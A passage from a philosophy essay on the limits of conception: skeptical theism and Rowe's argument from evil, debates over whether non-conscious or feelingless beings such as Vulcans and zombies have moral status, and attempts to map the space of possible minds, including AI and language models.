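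Rowe has a further problem even if the sample is representative. Suppose there are a million goods, and 1 in 10,000 of them would justify God in permitting the fawn's suffering. If we know a thousand goods chosen at random, the chance that none of them would justify him is about

$$0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.90.$$

We would then probably find no justifying good, even though a hundred existed and God needed only one. The gardener can say that *no* hot pepper flowers in early spring because she also knows that related plants tend to flower at similar times, but nobody has comparable knowledge about goods.

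### The argument from progress

Skeptical theists also argue from history that if humans discovered some goods only gradually, there may be others they have yet to discover. Howard-Snyder used this kind of argument in an earlier essay. Perrine, in *Skeptical Theism and Morriston's Humean Argument from Evil*, says that people have made progress in identifying good and evil, and that we have no reason to think this progress is complete.

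The argument has the same weaknesses as Hartmann's survey of Western morality. It does little to show that there are goods nobody *could* conceive, and some moral progress consists in applying familiar values more widely rather than discovering new ones. Slave owners, for example, already valued their own freedom, and the people who campaigned against slavery argued that others were entitled to it too.

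History may even support Rowe's argument. If people have discovered new goods over the centuries, we can check whether any of them justify suffering like the fawn's. Rowe would say that none do. If he is right, that is some evidence that undiscovered goods don't justify it either. The evidence is weak, since the goods people have discovered may differ from those they have missed.

### Rowe's later argument

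In 1996 Rowe tried to avoid the question of whether known goods are representative. He argued directly from the claim that no good we know of justifies God in permitting these evils ($K$) to the conclusion that God does not exist. He dropped the intermediate step of his earlier argument, that no good at all justifies them.

If God does not exist, $K$ is certainly true, because there is no God for anything to justify. If God exists, $K$ might have been false, since we might have known the good that justified him. So $K$ is evidence against God's existence. By the odds rule for failed attempts, we multiply the odds that God exists by the probability of $K$ if he exists.

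Suppose someone starts out thinking that God is as likely to exist as not, and that $K$ has a probability of 0.5 if God exists. The odds that God exists then fall from 1:1 to 1:2, so the probability falls from a half to a third.

Bergmann (2001), in *Skeptical theism and Rowe's new evidential argument from evil*, replies that Rowe still assumes the skeptical thesis about goods is false. If we have no idea whether the goods we know are representative, it is hard to see why the probability of $K$ if God exists should be 0.5 rather than, say, 0.99. At 0.99, $K$ lowers the probability that God exists only from 50 to about 49.7 per cent. Rowe could defend a lower figure by arguing that a loving God would tell us his reasons or at least comfort us, but skeptical theists would again reply that God may have an unknown reason for his silence.

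Bergmann's reply limits the strength of the evidence, but it doesn't show that there is none. Wykstra originally held that seeing suffering should not make us any less confident that God exists. To show how extreme this is, Almeida and Oppy imagine that we discover a billion planets in our galaxy where trillions of intelligent beings live in unrelieved misery, and then find the same in millions of other galaxies. On Wykstra's original view, this would be no evidence against a perfect being, even if we could think of no purpose for any of it.

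Even if each unexplained evil is weak evidence against God, all of them together may not be strong evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an example from astronomy. The first sunrise and sunset someone sees are evidence against the theory that the earth circles the sun but always keeps the same side towards it, but a thousand more are no evidence against the theory that the earth also spins. Similarly, unexplained evils count against a God who always makes his reasons clear, but further ones may not count against a God who usually hides them. The miserable planets are still relevant, because even if God usually hid his reasons, we could expect him to make some of his creatures happy.

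### Unknown evils

Paul Draper and others have objected that if there may be unknown goods, there may also be unknown evils, and that the two cancel out. Perrine discusses a version from Wes Morriston, who argues that our world's mixture of good and bad is much more likely if its creator is indifferent to us than if he is perfectly benevolent.

A skeptical theist may say that something unknown might lead a benevolent creator to make a world like ours. Morriston replies that something else unknown might equally lead such a creator to make a world even better than we would otherwise expect. He thinks that, taken together, these possibilities leave us with the same strong reason as before to expect a benevolent creator to make a better world than ours.

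Perrine answers with a story about a woman called Patricia, who gets lost in a factory that makes red and white widgets in separate rooms. She sees what look like red widgets on a distant conveyor belt and concludes that she is in a red-widget room. Then a voice on the intercom tells her that some percentage of the white-widget rooms shine red light on their widgets, but static drowns out the number. Patricia should now be less sure which room she is in. Pointing out that the percentage might, for all she knows, be tiny doesn't help, because it might also be large and she doesn't know which.

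Unknown goods and evils can cancel out when we decide what to do ourselves, but they still make us less sure what God, who would know the actual totals, would do. Suppose that, judging by everything we know, preventing a certain evil would be better than permitting it by 10 units. Suppose also that unknown considerations add 100 units to one side or the other, with equal probability. Preventing the evil is still better by 10 units on average, so we should prevent it if we go by averages. But the probability that preventing it is *actually* better is only a half.

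### Whether to rescue the child

Almeida and Oppy argue that skeptical theism would undermine ordinary moral decisions. Suppose a passer-by could stop the attack on the five-year-old at no risk to himself. He has an obvious reason to step in and can find no reason not to, so he concludes that there is none and that he should step in. Rowe's argument relies on the same kind of inference. If there might well be an unknown good that justifies God in letting the attack continue, there might also be one that justifies the passer-by in doing the same.

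Skeptical theists can't answer this objection by saying that we always act without knowing all the consequences. Almeida and Oppy point out that someone's choice of breakfast cereal might decide the next election. He can ignore this possibility because he thinks it is extremely unlikely. If he refused to give it any probability, he could not reason his way to a choice and might as well toss a coin. They think a skeptical theist who won't say how likely unknown goods are is in the same position about the child.

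Believers might reply that God has commanded us to help people. Almeida and Oppy answer that this reply gives up the main attraction of skeptical theism, which was supposed to defeat Rowe's argument by appealing only to human limitations. Believers might instead say that God has rights over us that we don't have over each other, as parents have special rights over their children. But we know about this difference, and it doesn't show that *unknown* goods are likely to depend on God's inaction and not on ours.

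Howard-Snyder replies that whether we should be in doubt about rescuing the child depends on our moral theory, whatever we think of skeptical theism. He borrows an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which a bandit in first-century Germany spares a pregnant woman who is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. If what we ought to do depends on *all* the consequences of our actions, we should already be in doubt about rescuing anyone. If it depends on what we can know, such as that a child is in danger and we could easily help, unknown goods don't matter and the passer-by should rescue the child.

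The second half of this reply is more persuasive than the first. Someone who cares about consequences can say that the unknown effects of a rescue are as likely to be good as bad, so saving the child is still better on average. Howard-Snyder objects that nobody could list every possible outcome, with its value and probability, in time to help. But a rescuer doesn't need such a list unless she has some reason to think that the unknown effects favour walking away.

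A theist may have such a reason. If he accepts Rowe's second premise, he believes that any evil God permits serves a purpose, and he may conclude that if he walks away and God does nothing, the attack must have been worth permitting. Some skeptical theists avoid this conclusion by distinguishing between an evil and the act of permitting it. A parent may let her son neglect his homework so that he learns responsibility, even though the bad mark does him no good. God may likewise leave it to us to protect each other, in which case we have every reason to do so. This explanation works less well for the fawn than for the child, because nobody was there to help the fawn.

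### Whether God would tell the truth

If God may have unknown reasons for permitting a child's murder, he may also have unknown reasons for lying to us. Erik Wielenberg and other philosophers use this possibility against skeptical theists who believe certain things only because God has revealed them. The usual example is the belief in an eternal afterlife of union with God. Skeptical theists cannot argue that God would not deceive us about this just because we see no good reason for him to, since they reject that kind of argument when Rowe makes it.

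The comparison with parents makes this worse. Parents tell a frightened child that an injection won't hurt, or that the old dog has gone to live on a farm. They love the child and lie for reasons the child wouldn't understand.

Rowe adds that believers cannot avoid the problem by working out what a good God would do. Christians may reason that a loving God would give the faithful the greatest good they can conceive, which is everlasting life with him. But skeptical theists say we do not know which goods there are or what they require. For all they know, it would be even better for God to save Satan and the other fallen angels, and he could do this only by letting the faithful perish.

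Critics make a similar argument about the physical world, that perhaps the earth is young and God has an unknown reason for making it look old. Skeptical theists can reply that we may trust our senses until we have a reason for doubt, without first proving that God isn't deceiving us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this kind of reply as less plausible for beliefs about the afterlife, where God's word seems to be the only evidence. A skeptical theist could still say that we may trust what we are told until we have a reason not to. But if he believes that God often acts for reasons we could never guess, he already has a reason to be less confident that God would always tell us the truth.

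### Without God

Skeptical theism does not require belief in God, which is why Howard-Snyder dislikes the name. An atheist can accept that we don't know whether the goods we know of are representative of all goods. Alston's six limitations are human limitations and would be the same if there were no God.

An ethicist with no view about God can therefore accept Bergmann's theses, but they concern a slightly different question from hers. Rowe could examine the known goods and ask whether any of them would justify the fawn's suffering. The ethicist wants to know whether there are kinds of good that nobody has conceived of, and examining the known goods won't help her, because people have conceived of all of them.

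In another respect, the ethicist needs less than the theist. Almeida and Oppy point out that Bergmann's theses might be about the goods in the actual world or about all the goods there could be. They agree with Rowe that goods in merely possible worlds can't justify God in permitting evils in ours, so the theist needs unknown goods that actually come about. To show that a list of the kinds of value is incomplete, the ethicist needs only a further kind that *could* exist, even if nothing ever has it.

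The comparison with infants doesn't help her, because it assumes that there is a parent. If God exists, someone already understands the goods we can't conceive and may be arranging events to bring them about. Without God, there may still be such goods, but we have no reason to expect them to be connected with suffering. An atheist could believe in many unknown kinds of good and still think that the fawn's death served no purpose.

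The atheist also avoids Wielenberg's objection, because she doesn't rely on God's word for anything. Almeida and Oppy's objection still applies to her if she refuses to say how likely unknown goods are to depend on letting the child die. But she can say that unknown goods are as likely to come from saving the child as from walking away, and none of her other beliefs imply that there must have been a good reason to let the attack happen.

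## Whether something other than consciousness could matter in itself

If Rowe's forest fire had burned only a mushroom instead of a fawn, few people would think that God needed a reason for allowing it. The usual explanation is that a fawn is conscious and a mushroom isn't. Some philosophers conclude that nothing can go well or badly for a thing that isn't conscious. Others suspect that consciousness is just one basis for mattering, the one humans know about.

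A *welfare subject* is anything that can be doing well or badly. A being has *moral status* if it matters in moral decisions for its own sake. On most views a dog has moral status and a cup doesn't, though we may have to be careful with a cup because it belongs to someone.

### Geoffrey Lee's aliens

Suppose that consciousness in humans is a kind of synchronised firing of neurons, about forty times a second, that combines information from different parts of the brain. In *Alien Subjectivity and the Importance of Consciousness*, Geoffrey Lee (2012) imagines aliens who also combine information and use it to guide what they do, but who have nothing like neurons. If consciousness just is this kind of firing, the aliens aren't conscious, and there is nothing it is like to be one of them.

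Most people would say these aliens have no inner life and lack something very important. Lee thinks they may have a state of their own that does for them what consciousness does for us and is just as significant. He calls such creatures *quasi-conscious*. An alien with an injured leg, for example, might be in quasi-pain.

His argument applies only if *reductive materialism* is true, the view that consciousness is nothing more than some complex physical property. It goes roughly as follows:

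1. If reductive materialism is true, consciousness is a complex physical property.
2. Introspection doesn't reveal this complex nature to us. Someone can have headaches all her life without learning anything about neurons.
3. How significant a complex property is depends on its complex nature, and perhaps on its physical surroundings.
4. So someone who studies consciousness from outside is in a better position to judge its significance than someone who merely has it.
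5. From outside, quasi-consciousness looks as significant as consciousness.
6. So if reductive materialism is true, we have reason to think that it is as significant.

To support the fifth step, Lee imagines a brilliant scientist who isn't conscious and knows everything about how humans and the aliens work. Lee doubts that this scientist would find anything special in the humans that the aliens lacked.

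Lee uses "significant" here to mean that a property marks an important division in nature, which he measures by how much the property helps to explain. He leaves moral significance for another occasion. He also admits that this explanatory sense isn't quite what he had in mind when he thought of consciousness as special, because consciousness might seem just as special if it had no effects.

So the argument weakens a common reason for thinking that quasi-pain isn't bad, though it doesn't establish that it is bad. We assume that an unconscious creature's "pain" doesn't matter because it is nothing like real pain. If the two are much more alike than we thought, we need another reason to think it doesn't matter. We could instead conclude that real pain matters less than we thought.

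The common view that the aliens have nothing comparable to consciousness relies on our failure to imagine being one of them. But we can imagine only conscious states from the inside, so in terms of the rule for failed attempts, our chance of success is zero whether or not the aliens have something comparable. Lee makes a similar point about borderline cases. People can't imagine being neither clearly conscious nor clearly unconscious, and they take this to show that it is impossible. But they can't imagine being unconscious from the inside either, and they are unconscious in every dreamless sleep.

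Lee's fifth step also relies on failing to think of something, in this case a feature that would make consciousness stand out to an outside observer. He gives one independent reason to doubt that such a feature exists. Scientists can describe a brain at many levels of detail. A general description applies to more creatures, while a detailed one explains more about each. There seems to be no correct way to weigh these advantages, so the level of description that picks out consciousness is unlikely to be better than all the others. The argument is reasonable, but Lee acknowledges that we have only the sketchiest outline of what happens in the brain during conscious experience. It is too early to expect anyone to have found the feature, even if it exists.

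The philosopher John Hawthorne objects to judging significance from outside. A man who smells burning cares whether it is true that his hair is on fire, not whether it is "true*", which means having a slightly different property that some false statements also have. An outside observer might think neither property matters much more than the other, but the man is right to care about truth. Lee replies that if a property's significance depends on a nature we can't see from the inside, it is hard to see how we could recognize that significance from there. His reply is weaker when applied to moral significance, because someone who burns her hand seems to learn something about why burns are bad that the unconscious scientist, for all his knowledge, has missed.

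A materialist could instead say that the aliens are conscious, because consciousness is whatever plays the right role. Lee answers that a definition broad enough to cover both a human baby and a sophisticated android might have to be so abstract that it would also cover a bumblebee or a smartphone.

He also describes a less exotic case, in which lobsters are only just conscious and another community has a word very like our "conscious" that only just excludes them. Its members think it is wrong to boil animals alive if they are "conscious", so they boil lobsters. Common sense implies that they have overlooked what matters. On one version of Lee's view, their boundary is as good as ours. Derek Parfit held a similar view about what it takes for a person to survive, but he refused to extend it to consciousness. He found it incredible that the difference between an unconscious creature and one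 in great pain could be just a matter of words.

### Andrew Lee's six reasons

Andrew Y. Lee argues in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter* (2025) that to be a welfare subject just is to be conscious, or at least to have the capacity for consciousness, as someone in a dreamless sleep does. He calls this the phenomenal theory of welfare subjects.

The theory holds that only conscious beings can benefit, but it leaves open what benefits them. It therefore allows for unknown kinds of good, including goods that aren't experiences. Someone could accept it and also believe that thermostats have desires, as long as she thought that only conscious beings are better off when their desires are satisfied.

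Andrew Lee's reasons for the theory are these:

1. Consciousness seems ethically significant, and the theory explains why. It would not be enough to say that some goods require consciousness, because most goods also require being made of atoms, which nobody thinks is ethically significant.
2. When people die, they lose the capacity for consciousness and stop being welfare subjects.
3. If the theory is true, we should expect people who are unsure whether something is conscious to be unsure about its moral status too, as they are with embryos, simple organisms and AI systems. We should also expect more debate about eating animals than about eating plants, and there is.
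4. Questions about welfare make sense for conscious beings but sound absurd for other things. It is odd to ask whether a houseplant has a life worth living, whether you are doing better than McDonald's, or how desirable it is to be in ChatGPT's position.
5. A good theory should identify a single basis for being a welfare subject, rather than a list of unrelated ones, and consciousness provides it.
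6. Welfare is how good things are *for* someone, and consciousness is how things feel *for* someone. It is natural to think that nothing can be good for a thing that has no point of view. Lee describes this thought as speculative but central.

The first reason shows at most that consciousness is one basis of welfare, and leaves open whether there are others. The second reason has a similar weakness. Death ends a person's memories, plans and ability to act as well as their consciousness, so the second reason doesn't show which of these losses matters.

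The third is evidence about what ethicists believe. Even if all of humanity had missed another basis of welfare, people would still disagree about embryos but not about cabbages.

The fourth depends most directly on what we can imagine. We can't put ourselves in ChatGPT's position if there is nothing it is like to be ChatGPT, but we also couldn't if it had some unfamiliar state that mattered. Lee can reply that he is talking about what "welfare" means rather than what we can picture, and he has an independent argument about meaning. People say that plants flourish, but they also say that a beehive is thriving, a corporation is doing well, and alcohol is bad for the liver. If the way we talk made plants welfare subjects, it would do the same for beehives, corporations and livers.

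He challenges his opponents to find a principled test that includes plants, animals and sophisticated AI systems but excludes corporations, livers, beehives and bacteria. He doubts that one exists. Being an organism isn't such a test, because bacteria are organisms and a conscious computer wouldn't be one. This no-alternatives argument works fairly well against someone who wants to include plants, but not against the claim that Geoffrey Lee's quasi-conscious aliens matter. A test that admitted only conscious and quasi-conscious creatures would presumably exclude plants along with livers and beehives.

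The fifth reason counts more strongly against the aliens having welfare, because Geoffrey Lee doubts that all quasi-conscious creatures have much in common. If welfare has a single basis, we have a reason to exclude the aliens that doesn't depend on what anyone can imagine. But we would first need a reason to think that it does. Part of Andrew Lee's argument is that it is hard enough to find one property that does everything we expect of a basis of welfare, and harder to find several. The strength of that argument depends on how likely philosophers were to find the others if they exist.

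The sixth reason connects two ideas we already have, so it doesn't rely on a failed search. Its weak point is the word "for", which may not mean the same thing in both halves of the argument. For example, two plus two equals four for everyone, but "for" here doesn't refer to anyone's point of view.

One might also compare favouring conscious beings with favouring one's own species. Andrew Lee (2022), in *Speciesism and Sentientism*, replies that some non-humans clearly have interests but nothing unconscious clearly does, which justifies treating the two kinds of favouritism differently in practice. Still, an unconscious thing might have interests that we haven't recognised, just as an animal can have an electric sense that nobody has noticed.

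### Chalmers's Vulcans

Many philosophers who think consciousness is necessary for moral status mean a particular part of it. Peter Singer, for example, holds that a creature has no interests unless it can suffer or enjoy things. Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, thinks Singer's view is close to obviously false.

Chalmers asks us to imagine Vulcans, named after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*. They see, think and act consciously but never experience pleasure, pain, happiness or any other good or bad feeling. They wouldn't eat a meal for enjoyment, but they may want to advance science or help their families because they judge these things important. Chalmers knows of no human like this. The closest example he mentions is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who can't feel physical pain and has little or no experience of fear, anxiety or sadness, but who has plenty of positive feelings.

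Suppose a runaway trolley will kill either one ordinary human or five Vulcans. Chalmers is sure that we should save the Vulcans, and that it would be monstrous to kill even one Vulcan to avoid an hour's drive. He wouldn't want to become a Vulcan, but he thinks their lives matter about as much as ours.

To support this intuition, Chalmers considers people who can feel only the faintest pleasures and pains. If they matter as much as everyone else, it is hard to see how Vulcans, who differ from them only slightly, could not matter at all. If they matter much less, then real people with mild feelings matter less than passionate ones, which Chalmers also finds monstrous.

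Singer's side can reply that zero feeling may be a real boundary, as zero width is for a strip of paper. Perhaps things can matter to a being only if it has some feeling, and even the faintest is enough.

This reply depends on the claim that nothing could matter to a Vulcan. People who make that claim have always had feelings, so they may be like Yetter-Chappell's philosopher dog, who couldn't conceive of a smell that didn't come from anywhere. They need a reason that doesn't depend on how empty a Vulcan's life seems to them. Declan Smithies offers one, using Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who turns on every radio he sees although he doesn't want to hear music or news and gets no pleasure from it. Radioman seems to have no good reason to do this, and Smithies argues that none of us would have good reasons to do anything if we had no feelings.

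Chalmers replies that Vulcans aren't like Radioman, because they think their goals are worth achieving. He also points out that neuroscientists distinguish between *wanting* and *liking*, attribute them to different brain systems, and argue that each can occur without the other. This is independent evidence that a creature could pursue goals without enjoying anything, but it isn't evidence about whether such a creature would have moral status.

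Another possible reason is Peter Railton's *resonance constraint*. Railton held that something can be good for a person only if she would find it at least somewhat compelling or attractive when rational and aware of it. But a Vulcan might find a scientific discovery compelling without enjoying it, so the constraint excludes Vulcans only if we also assume that finding something compelling requires feelings.

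The constraint is more of a problem for simpler minds. Smithies imagines a blob on the ocean floor whose only experience is an occasional sensation of brightness. He thinks it clearly has no moral status, because its life can't go better or worse. Chalmers is inclined to give it some status but is unsure. Andrew Lee considers a similar creature, Zero, which only ever sees grey. He thinks Zero is a welfare subject whose welfare is always exactly zero, just as a photon has an electric charge of zero, whereas the number three has no charge.

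Chalmers is less certain about *zombies*, which are imaginary beings as much like humans as possible but without consciousness. He would save one human rather than five zombies. But he would save a whole planet of zombies rather than one conscious chicken. He thinks zombies might matter, and even a one-in-a-thousand chance that each matters as much as a chicken would be reason enough to save a thousand of them instead.

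Chalmers suggests that consciousness is necessary because things can be meaningful, and so valuable, only *to* a conscious being. This is close to Andrew Lee's sixth reason, and like Lee, Chalmers calls it speculative. He allows that zombies or forests might have a lesser kind of welfare that means nothing to them.

The disagreement about feelings could affect how people treat AI. Chalmers thinks engineers are arguably closer to building systems that perceive and think than systems that feel, so the first conscious AI systems may resemble Vulcans. People who believed that only feelings counted would treat these systems as tools, which could be a moral catastrophe if Chalmers is right that conscious beings without feelings matter morally.

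### From Vulcans to zombies

Shepherd's *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies* compares three positions on what a being needs in order to matter in itself. On the first, it must have pleasant or unpleasant experiences. On the second, it must be conscious, but its experiences needn't be pleasant or unpleasant. On the third, it needn't be conscious.

Shepherd sees the attraction of the first position. He discusses David DeGrazia's example of angels who do what is right but have no feelings about it. DeGrazia thinks these angels have nothing at stake because they don't care emotionally whether they succeed. But the longer Shepherd thinks about angels and Vulcans, the less sure he is that their lives have no value. He then argues that anyone who sides with the Vulcans will find it hard to stop at the second position.

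Someone who holds the second position has to say what matters about a Vulcan's consciousness. Shepherd thinks it can't be just having experiences, because he sees no value in a world that contains only a creature with an experience of slight brightness. More such experiences don't seem to help, since adding worthless things together doesn't usually produce something valuable. He also imagines a lab-grown cluster of brain cells with simple eyes attached, which has vivid visual experiences but does nothing with them. The cluster doesn't seem to him to have moral status either.

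His best candidate is *acquaintance*, the direct contact that consciousness is supposed to give us with some things, such as our own headaches. If a Vulcan could have direct contact with something valuable, that might be good for the Vulcan. But on a strict definition, we are acquainted only with things whose existence we can't doubt. We can doubt whether a friend's kind gesture happened, so we may not be acquainted with much of what is valuable.

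Zombies can also be in contact with valuable things by knowing about them. A zombie could know that a painting is beautiful or that self-sacrifice is noble, and plan accordingly. If Vulcans matter because they are agents with plans, then zombies matter for the same reason. Shepherd imagines a zombie version of a Vulcan, which asks us to respect its goals and never claims to feel anything. He finds no good reason to respect the Vulcan's goals but not the zombie's.

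This last step is itself a noseeum inference. It is somewhat credible because Shepherd examined the likely candidates one by one, but he also says philosophers still have a lot of work to do on acquaintance.

He has independent evidence for part of his case. Psychologists have found signs that people's unconscious beliefs and intentions can guide them rationally, which suggests that rational thought doesn't require consciousness. Smithies disagrees, because he thinks a state can be rational only if whoever has it could examine it by introspection. In any case, the unconscious beliefs that psychologists study belong to conscious people, so this research can't show whether such beliefs would matter in a creature that was never conscious.

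Shelly Kagan defends the third position with a story. A scientist is about to dissect a robot child when its robot mother runs up and begs him to stop. Neither robot is conscious, but Kagan has no doubt that dissecting the child would be wrong. Uriah Kriegel replies that the story misleads us by calling the mother desperate and angry, which makes us imagine feelings that she doesn't have. If Kriegel is right, we misjudge this case because we can't help imagining consciousness, whereas the danger with Geoffrey Lee's aliens was that we couldn't imagine anything other than consciousness.

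Shepherd concludes that a reasonable person could hold any of the three positions. He thinks we should be less confident in all our intuitions about these cases, because philosophers' intuitions conflict and the same person's often change from one example to the next. The third position wouldn't require anything inconceivable, since knowledge and agency are familiar and the only new idea is that they might matter without consciousness.

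### Ethics without sentience

In *Ethics without Sentience* (2022), the philosopher François Kammerer argues that consciousness is unlikely to play any special part in making things valuable or giving creatures moral status. He compares conscious states with the unconscious states most like them, such as a human's pain and the closest unconscious state in an alien. He thinks the pain probably has no special value just because it is conscious.

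Kammerer assumes that materialism is true and that introspection gives us a mistaken picture of our conscious states. Most people think consciousness is special mainly because it seems special from the inside. But if both assumptions are true, introspection misrepresents an ordinary physical process, and how that process seems to us is poor evidence of its value.

The second assumption needs a lot of support. The blind walkers who thought they felt walls on their faces may have been wrong only about which sense they were using. Introspection would have to be wrong about something more basic for its errors to undermine the value of consciousness.

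Even if both assumptions are true, they remove only one reason for thinking that consciousness is special. To conclude that it probably isn't, we also have to assume that the other reasons fail, including Andrew Lee's argument that welfare needs a single basis. Materialists have some independent support for thinking that consciousness isn't special. Brains have countless physical properties, and hardly any of them mark a moral boundary, so it would be surprising if one of them alone determined what matters. But it would be less surprising if we had already established that some boundary exists and that consciousness fits it better than anything else.

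A more radical view, *illusionism*, holds that nothing is conscious in the relevant sense. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* points out that if illusionism is true and some things have moral status, then moral status can't require consciousness. Someone may be more certain that torturing a dog wrongs it than of any theory of consciousness. She then has a reason to leave room for another basis of moral status, even if she can't say what it would be. She can still refer to it as "whatever it is about the dog that makes this wrong", just as we can talk about "whatever Fred sees" without picturing it.

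## Judging the range of possible minds from the human case

Vulcans, zombies and Geoffrey Lee's aliens are human minds that a philosopher has altered in one respect. Minds that differ from ours in many respects are harder to invent, so some researchers have tried to map the *space of possible minds*, the range of all possible minds ordered by the ways they can differ. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) includes the animals that have lived on Earth, extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people might build.

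Macpherson took most of the scales for her map of the senses from physics. No science of minds is advanced enough to supply scales for the larger map of possible minds, so its makers have had to choose their own.

### Sloman's architectures

The British philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed such a map in 1984, in "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) describes his project as a survey of what different systems can do, followed by an explanation of their abilities in terms of how they process information. Sloman didn't want to sort things into those with minds and those without. He thought the space had many breaks, so that minds don't all shade gradually into one another.

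The differences Sloman listed include whether a system does one thing at a time or many in parallel, whether it can model other minds, and whether it can put off pursuing a goal. He also asked whether it has motives about its own motives, as smokers do when they wish they didn't want to smoke. Some of these dimensions come from computer science and others from the ways people ordinarily describe each other, but all of them concern information processing. If consciousness also depends on what a brain is made of, two systems could match on every dimension although only one was conscious.

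In a later paper, *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, Sloman (2002) divides a typical mind into three layers. *Reactive* mechanisms respond automatically, as when someone pulls her hand away from a hot pan. *Deliberative* mechanisms let her plan by considering what would happen if she did this or that. *Meta-management* monitors and redirects the other two, as when she notices that she has been worrying and decides to stop. Insects may have only the reactive layer, and rats may lack meta-management.

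Sloman argues that each architecture supports its own family of mental concepts. A purely reactive creature makes no plans, so it can't change its mind about one. He therefore doesn't expect concepts that fit adult humans to fit newborn babies, simple robots or bats. He contrasts this with physics, where there is only one kind of matter to describe. Chemists on another planet would presumably discover the same elements as chemists on Earth, but psychologists there might have words for mental states no human has ever been in.

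The physics comparison also suggests how people could learn about such states. Once physicists had a theory of what atoms are made of, they could describe kinds of matter nobody had thought of, such as isotopes. Similarly, someone who understood an alien's architecture could work out which states it can be in without imagining being in them. This is probably the best method anyone has proposed for describing unfamiliar minds. But people could use it only to learn what a state does, not what being in it is like, and only for architectures they already understand. Sloman's own three layers came from thinking about humans and other animals.

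### Minds as programs

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposes a way to list minds without choosing dimensions along which they differ. He assumes that materialism is true and infers that a computer could accurately simulate any animal or human mind. Every mind then corresponds to a program, and every program is a string of ones and zeros, which can be read as a number. Counting up through the whole numbers would eventually reach every possible mind, including those that nobody has conceived.

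Recognising which programs are minds is difficult. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, implies that no general procedure can do this for every program. Yampolskiy suggests stopping each test after a fixed time, but the test would then miss any mind that needed longer to be recognised.

The test also needs a definition of a mind. After considering humans, animals and intelligent machines, Yampolskiy defines a mind as a working intelligence that knows things about its environment, and he excludes anything that can't interact with its surroundings. Smithies's blob, whose only experience is an occasional sensation of brightness, would probably not qualify. A list of all the numbers includes every program, but someone who searches it using this definition will pick out only minds that resemble those of humans, animals and intelligent machines.

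Some philosophers would say that the list contains no minds. John Searle held that a computer only simulates thinking, and pointed out that nobody expects a simulated storm to leave us wet. If he is right, a mind needs something that no program can provide.

Yampolskiy also proves that there are infinitely many minds by imagining a mind whose favourite number is 7, then copies of it whose favourite numbers are 8, 9, and so on. The proof is sound if a single fact is enough to distinguish two minds, but it doesn't show that minds vary much, because the copies differ only in their favourite number. So even if human minds are a tiny part of an infinite range, as Yampolskiy describes them, it doesn't follow that the rest includes many kinds of mind unlike ours.

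He argues separately that humans could never fully understand some minds. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, and some minds have far more. We therefore can't match each of their states with a different state of our own, just as ten letters can't go into nine pigeonholes without two sharing one.

But we can understand a thing without having a separate thought for each of its states. A mechanical counter with enough dials has more possible states than a human brain, yet a child can understand how it works. Yampolskiy's large minds may be beyond our grasp only because of their size, like Hofweber's distances between grains of sand. He hasn't shown that they contain anything of a kind we couldn't conceive.

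### Shanahan's chart

Shanahan's chart, which includes a "void of inscrutability", places minds only by their likeness to humans and their capacity for consciousness. A healthy adult human would score high on both, and a brick would score low on both.

Likeness to humans is obviously measured by a human standard, but so is capacity for consciousness. Shanahan says that something has this capacity to the extent that we can apply our vocabulary of wakefulness, attention, feeling, emotion and so on to it. A state that this vocabulary has no word for therefore doesn't add to a being's score.

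Likeness to humans is also a poor guide to how much nonhuman minds differ from each other. Two towns that are each 300 miles from London may be next to each other or 600 miles apart. In the same way, an octopus and an intelligent cloud of gas could be equally unlike humans and have almost nothing in common with each other.

A single score for consciousness also hides differences. In his 2018 talk, Shanahan says that several aspects of consciousness usually occur together in humans but could occur separately. An AI might be aware of its surroundings but have no emotions and be unable to suffer, much like a Vulcan.

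The philosopher Jonathan Birch and his colleagues compare animals using five scores instead of one: how rich an animal's perception is, how rich its good and bad feelings are, how unified its experience is at any moment, how well it connects its experiences over time, and how self-aware it is. Separate scores are useful because an animal might score high on one and low on another. But all five are features of human experience, and the scores would not measure a sixth way in which an animal's experience might vary.

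### The missing dimension

Adding dimensions one by one gives no way to know when to stop. The Czech scientist Ivan Havel, whom Yampolskiy quotes, imagined a space with an axis for every conceivable ability, "whether human, machine, shared, or unknown". He was right to allow for unknown abilities, but nobody can place a mind on an axis without knowing what the axis measures. And because the space covers only conceivable abilities, it leaves out any that humans cannot conceive of.

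Suppose someone in 1700 gives minds marks out of ten for memory and for reasoning. A certain person gets 8 and 6. A machine from the future would get the same marks, so the distance between them on the chart is

$$\sqrt{(8-8)^2+(6-6)^2}=0,$$

and they seem to be the same kind of mind. But the chart leaves out how far someone could return a mind to an earlier state and let it carry on differently. People can do this with a language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots. Shanahan points out that a user can go back to an earlier point in a conversation and explore another continuation. If the person gets 0 for this and the machine gets 10, the distance becomes

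$$\sqrt{0^2+0^2+(10-0)^2}=10.$$

Nobody in 1700 would have thought of including this dimension, because every mind they knew would have scored zero on it.

A chart with a missing dimension can look full. If memory and reasoning are each divided into three levels, the chart has nine squares, and known animals might fill all of them. Adding a third dimension with three levels makes 27 boxes. If all the known animals are at the lowest level of the new dimension, they fill only nine. The other 18 were always empty, but the original chart had no empty squares to show this, just as Mendeleev's table had no gap for argon.

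Sometimes a missing dimension leaves a clue. If two minds have the same position on the chart but behave differently, they must differ in some way the chart doesn't show. Dalton had such a clue when he and his friends disagreed about the geranium. But there will be no clue if all the minds we have met score the same on the missing dimension, or if differences in it don't affect behaviour. Studying a thousand more mammals, for example, won't reveal a dimension on which all mammals are alike.

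### Introspection built for a different mind

We might hope that each kind of mind could at least report its own dimensions. Kammerer and the philosopher Keith Frankish (2023) proposed a research programme to find out what forms introspection could take in animals, machines and other possible minds. They define introspection as a process by which a system represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour as it goes along (reported in Comșa and Shanahan, 2025, *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*).

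This definition doesn't require a system to be conscious, or to observe its states directly, as people often suppose they observe their own. It therefore allows that an octopus might introspect in a way no human does. Heather Browning and Walter Veit added that researchers should consider what a system needs introspection for. A robot that lives among people, for example, might have to keep track of its own states to understand theirs.

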